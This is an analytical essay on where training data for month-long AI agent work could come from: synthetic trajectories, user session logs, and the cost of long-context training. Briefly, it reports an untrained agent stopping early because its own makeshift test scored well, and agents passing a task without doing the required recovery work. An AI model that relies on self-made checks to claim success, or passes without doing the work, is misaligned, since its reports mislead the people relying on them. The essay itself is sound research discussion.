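Zou and colleagues built 1,535 environments and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each one twice. The 2,852 trajectories they kept average 52.8 turns, and a tenth have about 98 or more. On nine other collections of command-line tasks, the same model averaged between 3.9 and 15.6 turns. After training on the long trajectories, Qwen3.5-27B solved 60.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 46.8%. It also improved on 11 other benchmarks. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, its pass rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

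These are large gains from fewer than 3,000 examples, but it isn't clear that length caused them. The experiments vary the teacher, the student's size and the number of trajectories, but not their length. A rival system, made by training the same base model on 32,000 trajectories, scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 55.8% for TerminalHorizon, a difference of less than three tasks.

Zou and colleagues also gave the model 12 hours on each of four research problems, before and after training. The trained model did better on all four, but each model had only one run per problem. One problem was to steer a warehouse robot with as few button presses as possible. The untrained model found a solution averaging 286 presses, then removed the part that made it efficient and submitted one that needed 466. The trained model submitted its best version, which needed 281. On another problem, the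 untrained model stopped after 12 minutes because its own makeshift test gave a high score.

### The teacher's limits carry over

Shen and colleagues found that student models sometimes slightly outperform their teachers. A student trained on about 8,000 trajectories from the web framework Django matched its teacher on Django repairs. The most capable models have no stronger teacher to imitate.

Teacher models are also weakest on the tasks that most need long trajectories. *AgentOmnia* (2026) reports that leading models can often produce valid trajectories for simple tasks directly, but struggle to stay consistent when many steps depend on each other. In the data from Song and colleagues, the success rate falls as attempts get longer, and most successes take 20 to 60 turns. Some of that decline must come from harder problems taking more turns. On a sample of 100 TerminalHorizon tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro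 passed 50% and another teacher, GLM-5.2, passed 44%.

A developer can partly compensate for a weak teacher by having it attempt each task many times and training the student on only the best attempts. Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated 9% success rate on month-long tasks, so about one attempt in eleven would be usable. This requires month-long tasks with graders that recognise good work, and such tasks are scarce.

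### What happens to the dead ends

Discarding failed attempts is common practice, and Han and colleagues go further by deleting edits that the agent later overwrites. Applied to the weather-station project, their method would remove the disk database from days 6 to 9, and probably the three days spent on the imaginary memory fault. Removing detours may improve the record of a short repair, but the trajectory of a month-long project loses most of its advantage over a finished artifact without them. Han and colleagues keep the rejected actions, though, as negative examples for a separate scoring model.

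*RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design training data, describes what different kinds of trajectories can teach. Successful trajectories show a way to reach the goal, and failed ones show mistakes such as a wrong plan or stopping too early. Recovery trajectories show an agent noticing that something has gone wrong and changing its plan, as the engineer did on day 10.

Zou and colleagues designed their filter to keep such episodes. Another AI model reads each trajectory without seeing whether it passed, and keeps it if the actions respond sensibly to evidence. It kept 93% of them. If the teacher passed about half of all the tasks, as it did in the sample, then at least 1,300 of the 2,852 trajectories kept ended in failure. The student still improved, whereas training on unfiltered trajectories made the model much worse in the daVinci-Agency experiment on chains of pull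 requests. The filter may explain the difference, since it rejects aimless repetition and persistent wrong assumptions. Without a version trained only on successes, there is no way to tell whether the failures helped or just did no harm.

### Invented feedback

An imitated environment is accurate only if the model correctly guesses what would have happened. Zeng and colleagues warn that trajectories made this way may contain extensive hallucinations, meaning plausible statements the model has made up. *ToolSpace* rates trajectories from synthetic environments as low quality and uses only the tool calls that match the names and formats of real tools.

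The weather-station engineer gave up her database because it was six times slower. A model simulating her computer would have to make up that figure. If it output "20% slower", she would have been right to keep the database, and a student would learn something false about databases from a sensible-looking trajectory.

Simulated feedback works better for short checks. Song and colleagues had their trained agent write eight repairs for each problem, then used a model that simulates running the tests to pick one. This raised the score from 61.4% to 70.8%. Always picking the best repair would have raised it to 76.2%, so the simulation achieved nearly two thirds of the possible gain. Predicting whether a small repair passes its tests is much easier than predicting how a database will perform on 40 gigabytes of weather data.

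Real software doesn't guarantee realistic feedback either. In one TerminalHorizon task, an agent had to restore a messaging service after a network fault. In several versions of the task, the fault never disrupted the application, so agents passed without doing the difficult recovery work. The system had to rebuild the task five times.

### Sameness and model collapse

*long form data bottlenecks might stall ai progress for years*, an essay criticising *AI 2027*, argues that synthetic project records would be rigid and much more uniform than real projects, because people would have to guide the models, and guidance takes little work only if the same instructions apply to every trajectory.

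In the TerminalHorizon sample, 13% of DeepSeek's actions and 16% of GLM's exactly repeated an earlier one. Some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning a test after changing the code. Developers can add variety by using several teachers, or by giving vague instructions that a teacher can interpret in different ways, as Shen and colleagues do. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), which trains agents to reason about images, has another model rewrite the reasoning but leaves the actions unchanged, so only the wording varies.

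Model collapse is a more serious form of the problem. If each model trains on the output of the one before, rare behaviour can disappear over several generations. Suppose an unusual but useful change of plan occurs in one attempt in 1,000. A set of 2,852 trajectories has a 6% chance of containing no example of it. A student trained on a set with no example will probably produce it less often, and the next student's training data may not include it either. Filtering for success speeds up the loss if unusual plans fail more often than ordinary ones.

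*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) cites several early papers that found training on synthetic data harmful and several that found it useful. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models stayed within 3% of their normal performance when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic, and did 8% to 15% worse above 30%. Performance fell most in mathematics and programming. The experiments covered only one to three generations.

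Those percentages probably don't apply to agents learning from a stronger teacher. The TerminalHorizon fine-tuning set is entirely synthetic, but training on it helped. Its trajectories include output from real programs, which gives the student information that the teacher didn't invent. A developer who trained each model on unchecked trajectories from the previous one would have much more reason to worry.

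### Does 1% synthetic data do harm?

The essay also claims that adding even 1% synthetic data to long-context fine-tuning makes a model measurably worse. The result comes from *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), the paper behind the ProLong data mix. The paper compares an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ordinary short conversations with versions in which synthetic questions and summaries based on long documents replaced some of the tokens.

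| Synthetic share of tokens | Average score on six long-text tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

The essay reports the result correctly, but the result is weak evidence about project records. The drop at 1% is small, and the score at 10% is slightly higher than at 3%, so part of the difference may be noise. Only the 50% version did much worse. The synthetic data also contained no agents carrying out tasks. The researchers note that earlier work reached the opposite conclusion, and suggest that a larger set of short conversations might have prevented the damage.

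*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) gives sceptics better support. It compared fine-tuning on synthetic and real data for tasks involving long texts. The best synthetic data came within 2% to 4% of real data on two tasks but fell 33% short on another. More realistic synthetic data sometimes did worse than obviously artificial data, so developers can't judge a trajectory's quality just by how natural it looks. These tasks also involved finding information in text rather than carrying out a project.

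### Twenty stages in a row

Long projects are also hard to generate because each added stage is another chance to fail. If an attempt passes each stage with probability p and one failure ends it, the share that completes n stages is pⁿ. At 70% per stage, 17% of attempts complete five stages and 0.08% complete twenty.

| Chance of passing each stage | Complete 5 stages | Complete 20 stages | Stages run per completed 20-stage project, starting over after a failure | Stages run, repeating only the failed stage |
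|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | about 4,170 | 29 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 72 | 22 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 22 | 20 |

In the 70% row, starting over uses about 146 times as many stages as repeating only the failed one. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, when the agent gives a wrong answer, the system keeps that answer, adds a message about the error and lets the agent continue, so the trajectory records both the mistake and the correction.

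But a system has to know where the project went wrong to restart it from the right point. If it restarted the weather-station project from day 14, it would not reconsider the engineer's choice on day 10, so it would face the same consequences.

Partial credit makes incomplete attempts usable for training. An attempt that passes 12 of 20 stages still contains 12 stages of useful decisions, and the line-overlap score of Shen and colleagues rewards a patch that is only partly right. But we can't tell from an unfinished project whether its early decisions would have led to a good result, and partial credit needs a reference solution or a set of milestones to measure against.

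People could correct the stages that fail. At a 70% pass rate, an average of six stages in twenty would need correcting. If an expert spent four hours on each, at $150 an hour, the corrections would cost $3,600, about a seventh of the cost of recording a whole month. The cardboard-folding robot suggests that such corrections can be very valuable. Han and colleagues automate this kind of correction with a checker that has access to the answer, but a developer can't do this for a project that nobody has completed.

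Better teacher models may help more than any of these techniques. Raising the per-stage pass rate from 70% to 90% makes completing a twenty-stage project about 150 times as likely. Each generation of models can therefore produce longer trajectories for the next, as long as someone keeps supplying longer tasks with reliable graders. Once no better teacher exists, a model has to improve by learning from its own scored attempts.

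### How long the published trajectories are

For comparison with these trajectories, a person who takes two to five minutes to read the result of one action and carry out the next would complete about 2,000 to 5,000 actions in a 167-hour month of work. The time per action is a rough assumption, since some actions take seconds and others require an hour's thought.

| Synthetic data | Length of one trajectory | Estimated human time |
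|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's search trajectories | about 12 tool calls on average | 25 minutes to 1 hour |
| SWE-Master | mostly 20–60 turns, at most 100 | 40 minutes to 5 hours |
| SERA | often 32,000 tokens or more, at most 115 steps | at most 4–10 hours |
| TerminalHorizon | 53 turns on average | 2–4 hours |
| TerminalHorizon, longest tenth | about 98 turns or more | at least 3–8 hours |
| daVinci-Agency | 116 tool calls and 85,000 tokens on average | 4–10 hours |

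The Nvidia figure comes from *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes about 7,000 such trajectories that the company used to train its Nemotron 3 Super model. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports an average of 45,000 tokens across search, engineering and science tasks.

By this estimate, even the daVinci-Agency trajectories cover only about 2% to 6% of a month. At their rate of about 730 tokens per tool call, a month would take 1.5 to 3.7 million tokens, but TerminalHorizon's training sequences can hold at most 262,144.

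The 12-hour research runs lasted longer, but they include time spent waiting for programs to finish, and Zou and colleagues used them to test the model rather than train it. Leading AI companies may have much longer trajectories that they don't publish. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon implies that it sometimes completes tasks that would take a person about two days of work, so a company with access to such a model and enough suitable tasks could already collect trajectories for tasks of that length.

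## Do logs of agents working for users fill the gap?

Synthetic trajectories rarely involve a real customer who needs the result. Companies that sell agents have trajectories from real users, because a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can log the whole exchange whenever someone asks it to fix a program.

### What a session log contains

A session is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent. Its log holds the user's requests, the agent's replies and each tool call with its result, including where the user interrupted, corrected the agent or told it to undo something. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from public GitHub projects, linked them to commits and marked which lines the person wrote and which the agent wrote.

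Suppose the weather-station engineer had worked with an agent throughout her project.

| Moment | What the session logs would hold | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4: she drops her first guess | The flat memory measurements and her request to look elsewhere | Why she didn't measure for another day |
| Day 7: a library won't install | The error message | Very little |
| Day 9: the database is six times slower | The timing | How slow would have been acceptable |
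| Day 10: she talks to her colleague | A new request: "process the archive in time slices" | The phone call |
| Day 14: a user demands the old order | Her request, perhaps with the user's message pasted in | How much this user mattered |

The logs would preserve the failed installation and the timing, which her Git history lost. They would record reasons less well, which is why Kim calls such logs necessary but insufficient. They also miss anything the engineer did without the agent, such as editing a file by hand.

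Some logs also omit failed attempts. The tool behind SWE-chat saves a session only if the developer commits something from it. If the engineer had thrown away the database without a commit, those days would be missing from the log. Baumann and colleagues rate the average session in their data at 73 out of 100 for success. They calculate that if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the true average would be 51.

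### How long people let agents work

Most published measurements count turns. A turn in these studies is one request and everything the agent does before it stops, which may include many actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an early release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported using the SpecStory tool.

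| What was measured | Typical value | Long end |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Code turn (Anthropic, February) | 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes in early January |
| One Claude Code turn in SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) | 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 55 minutes |
| One Claude Code session (Anthropic, June) | 4 turns of about 10 actions each | Some turns had over 100 actions |
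| User messages in one session (Tang and colleagues) | 3 in Cursor, 5 in Claude Code | – |

These are machine times, and an agent can do several hours of human work in 45 minutes. OpenAI instead had a model estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. In May 2026, more than 70% of individual users gave Codex at least one task of over an hour, and about a quarter gave it one of over eight hours. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the sample included only users who had allowed training on their queries, and that OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional. The percentages also count users rather than tasks, so someone who delegated one long job counts the same as someone who delegates long jobs every day.

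These measurements count turns, sessions or single requests, so none gives the share of projects that last days or weeks. The longest category in OpenAI's figures starts at about one working day. A month-long project could be logged as a hundred short sessions, and the figures would not show that the sessions belong together.

### Can separate sessions be joined?

By the earlier estimate, a month of work takes a person 2,000 to 5,000 actions. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, so a month of work would fill 50 to 125 sessions. SWE-chat's sessions are longer, averaging about 111 tool calls, so a month would fill 18 to 45 of them.

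Anthropic says it can link Claude Code requests across sessions and follow a whole workflow. It cannot reliably do this for customers who build their own agents on its API, where it sees only separate requests. A company that runs its own agent product can therefore assemble project records much more easily than one that only supplies the model.

The obvious way to link sessions in public data is by repository. SWE-chat covers 707 repositories, with an average of about 25 sessions each, but one very large project accounts for about 16% of the sessions, nearly 2,900. These come from the company that makes the logging tool, working on its own code over several months. They may be the closest thing in the open data to a record of a long project with all its requests and corrections.

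Sorting the logs into projects would still be hard, because sessions and commits don't always match one to one. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions clearly to committed code in only 47.7% of cases. In the weather-station repository, somebody would have to separate work on the crash from unrelated repairs made in the same weeks. Any question the engineer asked another company's chatbot would be in that company's logs.

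Joining sessions is useful because later ones show how earlier decisions turned out. In its June study, Anthropic had to judge success from the transcript alone, which did not show whether people went on to use the code or threw it away. If the logs of day 10 and day 14 are joined, a model can learn that the slices made the old order hard to restore. Tang and colleagues found that misunderstandings between developers and agents persist across adjacent sessions in the same repository, so neighbouring sessions do contain information about each other.

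### What researchers can download

In their position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers train and test agents on working alone, although users give partial instructions, check the results and change their minds. They call open data on conversations between people and coding agents "starkly lacking" and ask companies to share anonymised logs.

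One of their proposals bears directly on long projects. They define an agent's adaptability as

A = E[Perf(C_k) − Perf(C_0)]

where C_0 is the agent before it has worked with a user, C_k is the same agent after k sessions, Perf is its score on later tasks, and E is the average over users and tasks. On current benchmarks A is zero by design. SWE-bench contains 850 tasks from Django, and solving one has no effect on the next. Developers get around this in practice by keeping files of instructions that the agent rereads in every session.

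Open data has grown since then, although each collection has a gap that matters for project records.

| Collection | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Leaves out work that users abandoned entirely |
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions | Often doesn't identify the agent |
| *AgentLogs* | Hundreds of thousands of sessions | Every session starts in a fresh workspace |
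| TraceLab | – | Removes prompts, tool inputs and agent output |

*AgentLogs* (2026), which also describes TraceLab, covers agents that run on GitHub's servers, nearly all of them GitHub's own Copilot. Developers assign an agent a task and receive a pull request, so failed attempts are easier to find than in SWE-chat. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns open logs of real sessions into a benchmark that tests agents in conversation with a user.

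No open collection supplies enough long, varied projects for testing, so the most recent benchmark generates them. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used a strong model to plan a series of dependent changes to an existing program and a weaker model to write the code and tests for each. This was repeated for three rounds of increasing difficulty and cost about $57 per task. The weaker model also played the user, revealing the requirements gradually, complaining about faults, and leaving if its confidence in the agent fell to zero.

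Deng and colleagues drew their simulated users' habits from SWE-chat and grouped them into four types. Agents passed over 75% of the tests for new features when the user behaved like a software architect, but under 25% when the user behaved like someone who can't code. This difference suggests that much of what makes a long project succeed comes from the user's side of the conversation, which synthetic trajectories mostly leave out. The simulated non-coder has one advantage over a real one, because the model playing the user can run tests on the agent's work, which a real non-coder would struggle to do.

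### Who holds the private logs

The companies that run the agents hold the largest collections of logs, and the rules for training on these logs depend on the type of account. Contracts with business customers generally bar training, as described earlier, but individual users get different terms. The table shows the rules at the end of 2025, and companies change them often.

| Company | Training on individuals' conversations | How long the company keeps them |
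|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If the user allows it; the choice covers Claude Code sessions | Five years if allowed, otherwise 30 days |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini app) | Yes, while the user's activity setting is on | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed |

How long a company keeps its logs matters more for project records than for ordinary chat data. A four-week project has 20 working days but spans 28 calendar days, so it barely fits within a 30-day retention limit. Under the same limit, the company would delete the first sessions of a six-week project before the outcome was known. A five-year limit is more than long enough for both.

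The permitted logs also overrepresent individuals, including hobbyists and people working for themselves, because professional teams do much of the month-long software work and often use accounts whose contracts forbid training. The logs could still cover many projects. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, or about 87 hours a month. If one in a hundred of the 235,000 people in Anthropic's June sample spent a month mainly on one project and allowed training, the company could assemble 2,350 rough project records. Recording the same number of paid experts would cost about $59 million.

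Competing AI companies can't easily obtain these logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. Software developers may publish their own sessions, as contributors to SWE-chat did, but about 69% of that dataset comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. It is less clear whether Anthropic's ban applies to a competitor who only downloads the dataset.

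### What companies have learned from product logs

Companies seldom disclose how much training on logs improves a model. The clearest published example is Cursor, whose code editor suggests a programmer's next edit. Wang and colleagues report that Cursor trained on more than 400 million decisions a day to accept or reject a suggestion. Cursor illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

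0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to keep quiet when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor reported in 2025 that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This works because the user's verdict arrives within seconds and is usually right, but a verdict on a project decision can stay wrong for days. The weather-station engineer was satisfied with her time slices on day 13, and by day 17 she had discarded half of them. A model rewarded for her approval on day 13 would have learned to make the same mistake.

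Companies also pay people to judge logged conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several possible replies. OpenAI removes usernames and filters for personal information, but concedes that some details get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers. Such ratings improve single replies, but a contractor who sees one conversation can't tell whether the user should have abandoned the project a week earlier.

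### Waiting for agents that people trust

Logs of long projects seem to depend on the ability they are supposed to teach, because people will give an agent a month of work only once they trust it to do that much. Users may even delegate less than agents can handle. Anthropic argues in its February study that Claude Code could already work more independently than its users allow.

Agent logs can still contain parts of a month-long project, though, because a person can run the project and give the agent only pieces of it. Anthropic's June study found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to do and which approach to take, while the agent makes about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. The planning decisions are the most important ones to have in a project record, and they already appear in the logs as requests.

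Users' corrections are the other useful part of these logs. Like the operators who rescued the cardboard-folding robot, users step in at a point the agent itself has reached. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted or objected after about half of their prompts, though the small model they used to identify objections agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. Users sometimes explain what was wrong and sometimes just write "undo that".

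Corrections with a recorded outcome are much rarer. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 misunderstandings in their 20,574 sessions, but only 9.33% of them, about 1,500, had a resolution visible in the log. Users had to push back explicitly in roughly 1,400 of those. For the rest, the logs contain a complaint but don't show whether the agent fixed the problem.

The supply of human corrections may also shrink as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Longer tasks could offset this by giving people more to correct, but a user who returns after an agent has worked alone for a day will probably comment on the result without seeing the decision that caused the problem.

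## How long a record can a model be trained on?

Even a complete record of one month-long project, made by paid experts or pieced together from user logs, may be too long for a model to learn from in one piece.

### The size of a month's record

METR's month has 167 working hours. At 1,000 tokens a minute, the record comes to

167 × 60 × 1,000 ≈ 10 million tokens

or about 7.5 million words. A thousand tokens a minute is about three times as fast as most people read, so the estimate leaves room for program output that the engineer only skims. The total depends mostly on what the record keeps.

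| What the record keeps | Assumption | Tokens for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Daily notes | 500 tokens a day | 10,000 |
| Commands and edits, without their results | 2,000–5,000 actions of 100 tokens | 200,000–500,000 |
| Actions, results and reasoning | 2,000–5,000 actions of 730 tokens, as in daVinci-Agency | 1.5–3.7 million |
| Everything the engineer reads, writes and says | 1,000 tokens a minute | 10 million |
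| All of that and the screen | One screenshot every 10 seconds, 1,500 tokens each | 100 million |

The third row would keep most of the important information about the weather-station project, including the day 9 timing. A record of a designer's month of work might make little sense without what was on the screen.

A context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a million tokens as standard among leading proprietary models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports windows of that size for two models that anyone can download. A month of actions, results and reasoning would fill that window one and a half to four times, and the 10-million-token record would fill it ten times. When DeepSeek tested its models as coding agents, it capped them at 512,000 tokens and 500 steps.

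### The lengths developers train on

Developers can extend a model's context window after training, so a long window doesn't mean the model learned from texts of that length. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, whose window was then extended to 512,000 tokens for use.

Most pretraining uses much shorter sequences. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) puts the usual length at 8,192 tokens. *Moby-Dick* has 283,267 tokens without its chapter headings, so a model trained at that length sees it as 35 fragments and has to predict the end without seeing the beginning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a sequence length of 4,096 tokens for all 10.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

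Other developers lengthen the sequences as training goes on. *Motif 3* (2026) describes moving from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 256,000, with about 5% of the corpus rebuilt as long documents for the last stage. DeepSeek went from 4,000 to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. A million-token sequence may still hold many short documents, because DeepSeek packs several into one sequence and blocks attention between them.

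Long documents are also scarce. Freeburg reports that books made up about 15% of The Pile in 2020 but only 0.2% of Dolma, another open collection, in 2024. Dolma's successor has no books source. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) reports gathering 134,740 documents averaging 140,000 tokens. Another 13% of the training tokens came from the researchers' own recordings of agents playing games and solving long tasks. Those recordings resemble project records more than books do, though nothing suggests that any of them covers weeks of work.

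### Why training costs more than reading

A model reads a text by processing each token once and storing a compact summary of it. Training also runs backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This step uses the activations, which are the intermediate values each layer computed for each token, so the computer must either store them or compute them again.

*INTELLECT-3* (2025) gives dimensions that make the scale clear. Its model has 46 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. Keeping only those outputs, at two bytes per number, a 48,000-token sequence needs

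48,000 × 4,096 × 46 × 2 bytes ≈ 18 gigabytes

A 10-million-token record would need about 3.8 terabytes, which would fill 47 of Nvidia's H100 chips before they held any of the model itself.

The work required for attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, grows even faster. Standard attention compares every token with all those before it, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Processing 10 million tokens as one sequence takes about 1,200 times as many comparisons as processing them in pieces of 8,192.

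*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a two-trillion-parameter model at Nvidia, using 512 chips and keeping each training step at about four million tokens.

| Sequence length | Sequences in each step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 512 | 5.1 seconds |
| 64,000 | 64 | 7.0 seconds |
| 256,000 | 16 | 12.4 seconds |
| 1 million | 4 | 35.8 seconds |

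Full attention rose from 3% of the chips' activity at the shortest length to 64% at the longest, although some of this model's layers use a kind of attention that needs less compute.

Longer records also leave fewer examples in each training step (middle column). Each step adjusts the model according to the average of its examples, and four documents give a much less representative average than 512. DeepSeek's largest steps hold 94.4 million tokens, enough for about 23,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens but only nine records of 10 million. A step based on nine projects would pull the model towards the quirks of those nine.

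### Sharing the sequence, or attending to less of it

One remedy is to divide a sequence among many chips. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the basic version, sequence parallelism, in which each chip stores the activations for its own stretch of tokens. Context parallelism also divides the attention calculation, so the chips must exchange information about their stretches. Fan and colleagues split each million-token sequence among 128 chips. At that length, the chips could do almost no computing during these exchanges.

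*Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) adds two ways to save memory, processing some steps one slice of the sequence at a time and moving some activations off the chip until they are needed. Speed tests using these methods have run on sequences well past a million tokens. *Untied Ulysses* (2026) reports runs of up to five million tokens on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but warns that activation memory becomes the bottleneck above two million. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026) cites an earlier project that needed 256 chips to extend a model's context window to four million tokens.

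Dividing a sequence among chips also leaves fewer chips to process other examples. The INTELLECT-3 team trained by reinforcement learning on sequences of up to 48,000 tokens, though some harder tasks needed at least 64,000. Splitting each sequence across two chips let them reach 256,000 tokens, but it halved the number of examples they could process in parallel and lowered accuracy, so they did not use it.

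Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token draw on only a selection of earlier ones. In DeepSeek's larger model, about half the layers merge every four earlier tokens into one entry, and a small search component picks the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token. At a million tokens, that is about 0.4% of the entries. The other layers merge 128 tokens at a time and use all the resulting entries. DeepSeek calculates that, with a million tokens in the window, each new token takes 27% of the computing and 10% of the memory that its previous model needed. These figures are for running the model, and DeepSeek gives no matching figures for training.

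However, the search component can miss relevant entries. A remark from day 10 helps on day 14 only if the search finds it among hundreds of thousands of entries. Long training examples seem to improve the search. *Latent Sparse Attention* reports that accuracy on a million-token test rose by 0.036, on a scale from 0 to 1, when sequences of 512,000 and a million tokens made up a larger share of the training data. Only about 120 of those sequences were a million tokens long.

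Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. The summary loses detail as the text grows, which is presumably why the Nvidia model keeps some layers of full attention. Another approach is to train on short sequences and rely on the method to work on longer ones. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) used training sequences of 32,768 tokens and timed the trained model on inputs of up to two million.

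| Model or experiment | Longest training sequence | Share of a 10-million-token record |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4,096 | 0.04% |
| *INTELLECT-3*, reinforcement learning | 48,000 | 0.5% |
| *TuringLLM* | 128,000 | 1.3% |
| *Motif 3* | 256,000 | 2.6% |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1 million | 10% |
| *Untied Ulysses*, speed and memory tests only | 5 million | 50% |

DeepSeek has also adapted its reinforcement learning system to million-token sequences, where interruptions can bias training. If a chip fails and the system restarts unfinished attempts from the beginning, short attempts are more likely to be completed, so the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one saved.

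### Does attention spread too thin?

The essay criticising *AI 2027* argues that longer windows can't work well, because attention must become diluted. The weights that a token gives to the others always add up to 1, so with N tokens the average weight is 1/N. The arithmetic is right, but an average doesn't limit any single weight. If one token's relevance score exceeds all the others by a margin Δ, its weight is

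w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

To give the right token half of all the attention, the model must score it about ln N higher than the others, where N is the number of tokens in the text. That margin is 8.3 for 4,096 tokens, 13.8 for a million and 16.1 for 10 million, so it doesn't quite double while the text gets about 2,400 times longer. Tokens that look equally relevant are a bigger problem. If nine others score as high as the right one, it can't get more than a tenth of the attention, however short the text.

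*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests how text length and similarly worded statements affect recall in five small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to retrieve a fact hidden in text of various lengths. With neutral filler, four of the five models kept accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 at up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four did so at up to 32,000. When the filler consisted of statements worded like the fact, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention that the fact received explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' error, and length explained 2% to 8%.

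That result may not hold for models a thousand times larger. It is also less reassuring for project records than it first appears, because a long project produces many competing statements. By day 17, the weather-station record contains two versions of the slicing code, several timings of the same program, and an output requirement that contradicts an earlier assumption. A model has to identify which of these still apply.

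In tests, larger models also did worse on harder tasks, and somewhat worse on longer inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, which is built to choose between given options. Jev's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. All three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. The longer questions may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but every model's performance collapsed on harder versions of the tasks.

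DeepSeek compared three models on two tests at a million tokens. In MRCR, a model must find a particular passage among many similar ones, and in CorpusQA, it must answer questions about a large collection of documents.

| Model | MRCR, 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

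The essay's 2025 example of a long-window model, GPT-4.1, fell to 60% accuracy on simple recall at 128,000 tokens. The best score on MRCR, another recall test, is now 92.9 at about eight times that length. Dilution evidently isn't a mathematical barrier, but the lower CorpusQA scores suggest that combining evidence from across a long record is still hard.

### KLong: learning a long task in pieces

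A developer can also cut a trajectory into pieces that fit the window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong* to train a 106-billion-parameter model for PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research. An agent receives a research paper and has up to 12 hours to write code that repeats the main experiments, without seeing the original code. A judge model then marks the code against a detailed list of criteria, without running it.

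Liu and colleagues needed many more papers with criteria than PaperBench provides, so they built a pipeline called Research-Factory:

1. One agent collects papers from three leading machine-learning conferences over the past five years.
2. A filter keeps the papers of high quality and impact, and the system blocks access to each paper's official code.
3. A second agent reads the paper and its official code and writes the marking criteria.
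4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep the trajectories that pass a quality check and score well.

This produced thousands of trajectories, most of them too long for the student's context window. In trajectory-splitting fine-tuning, the researchers cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the same opening, p, before every piece:

piece = [p, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_L, a_L]

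Here s is what the agent observed, a is what it did next, and L is the number of steps in the piece. The opening p contains the task description and the part of the trajectory where the agent reads the paper. The student learns to predict each action from the opening and the earlier steps in the same piece.

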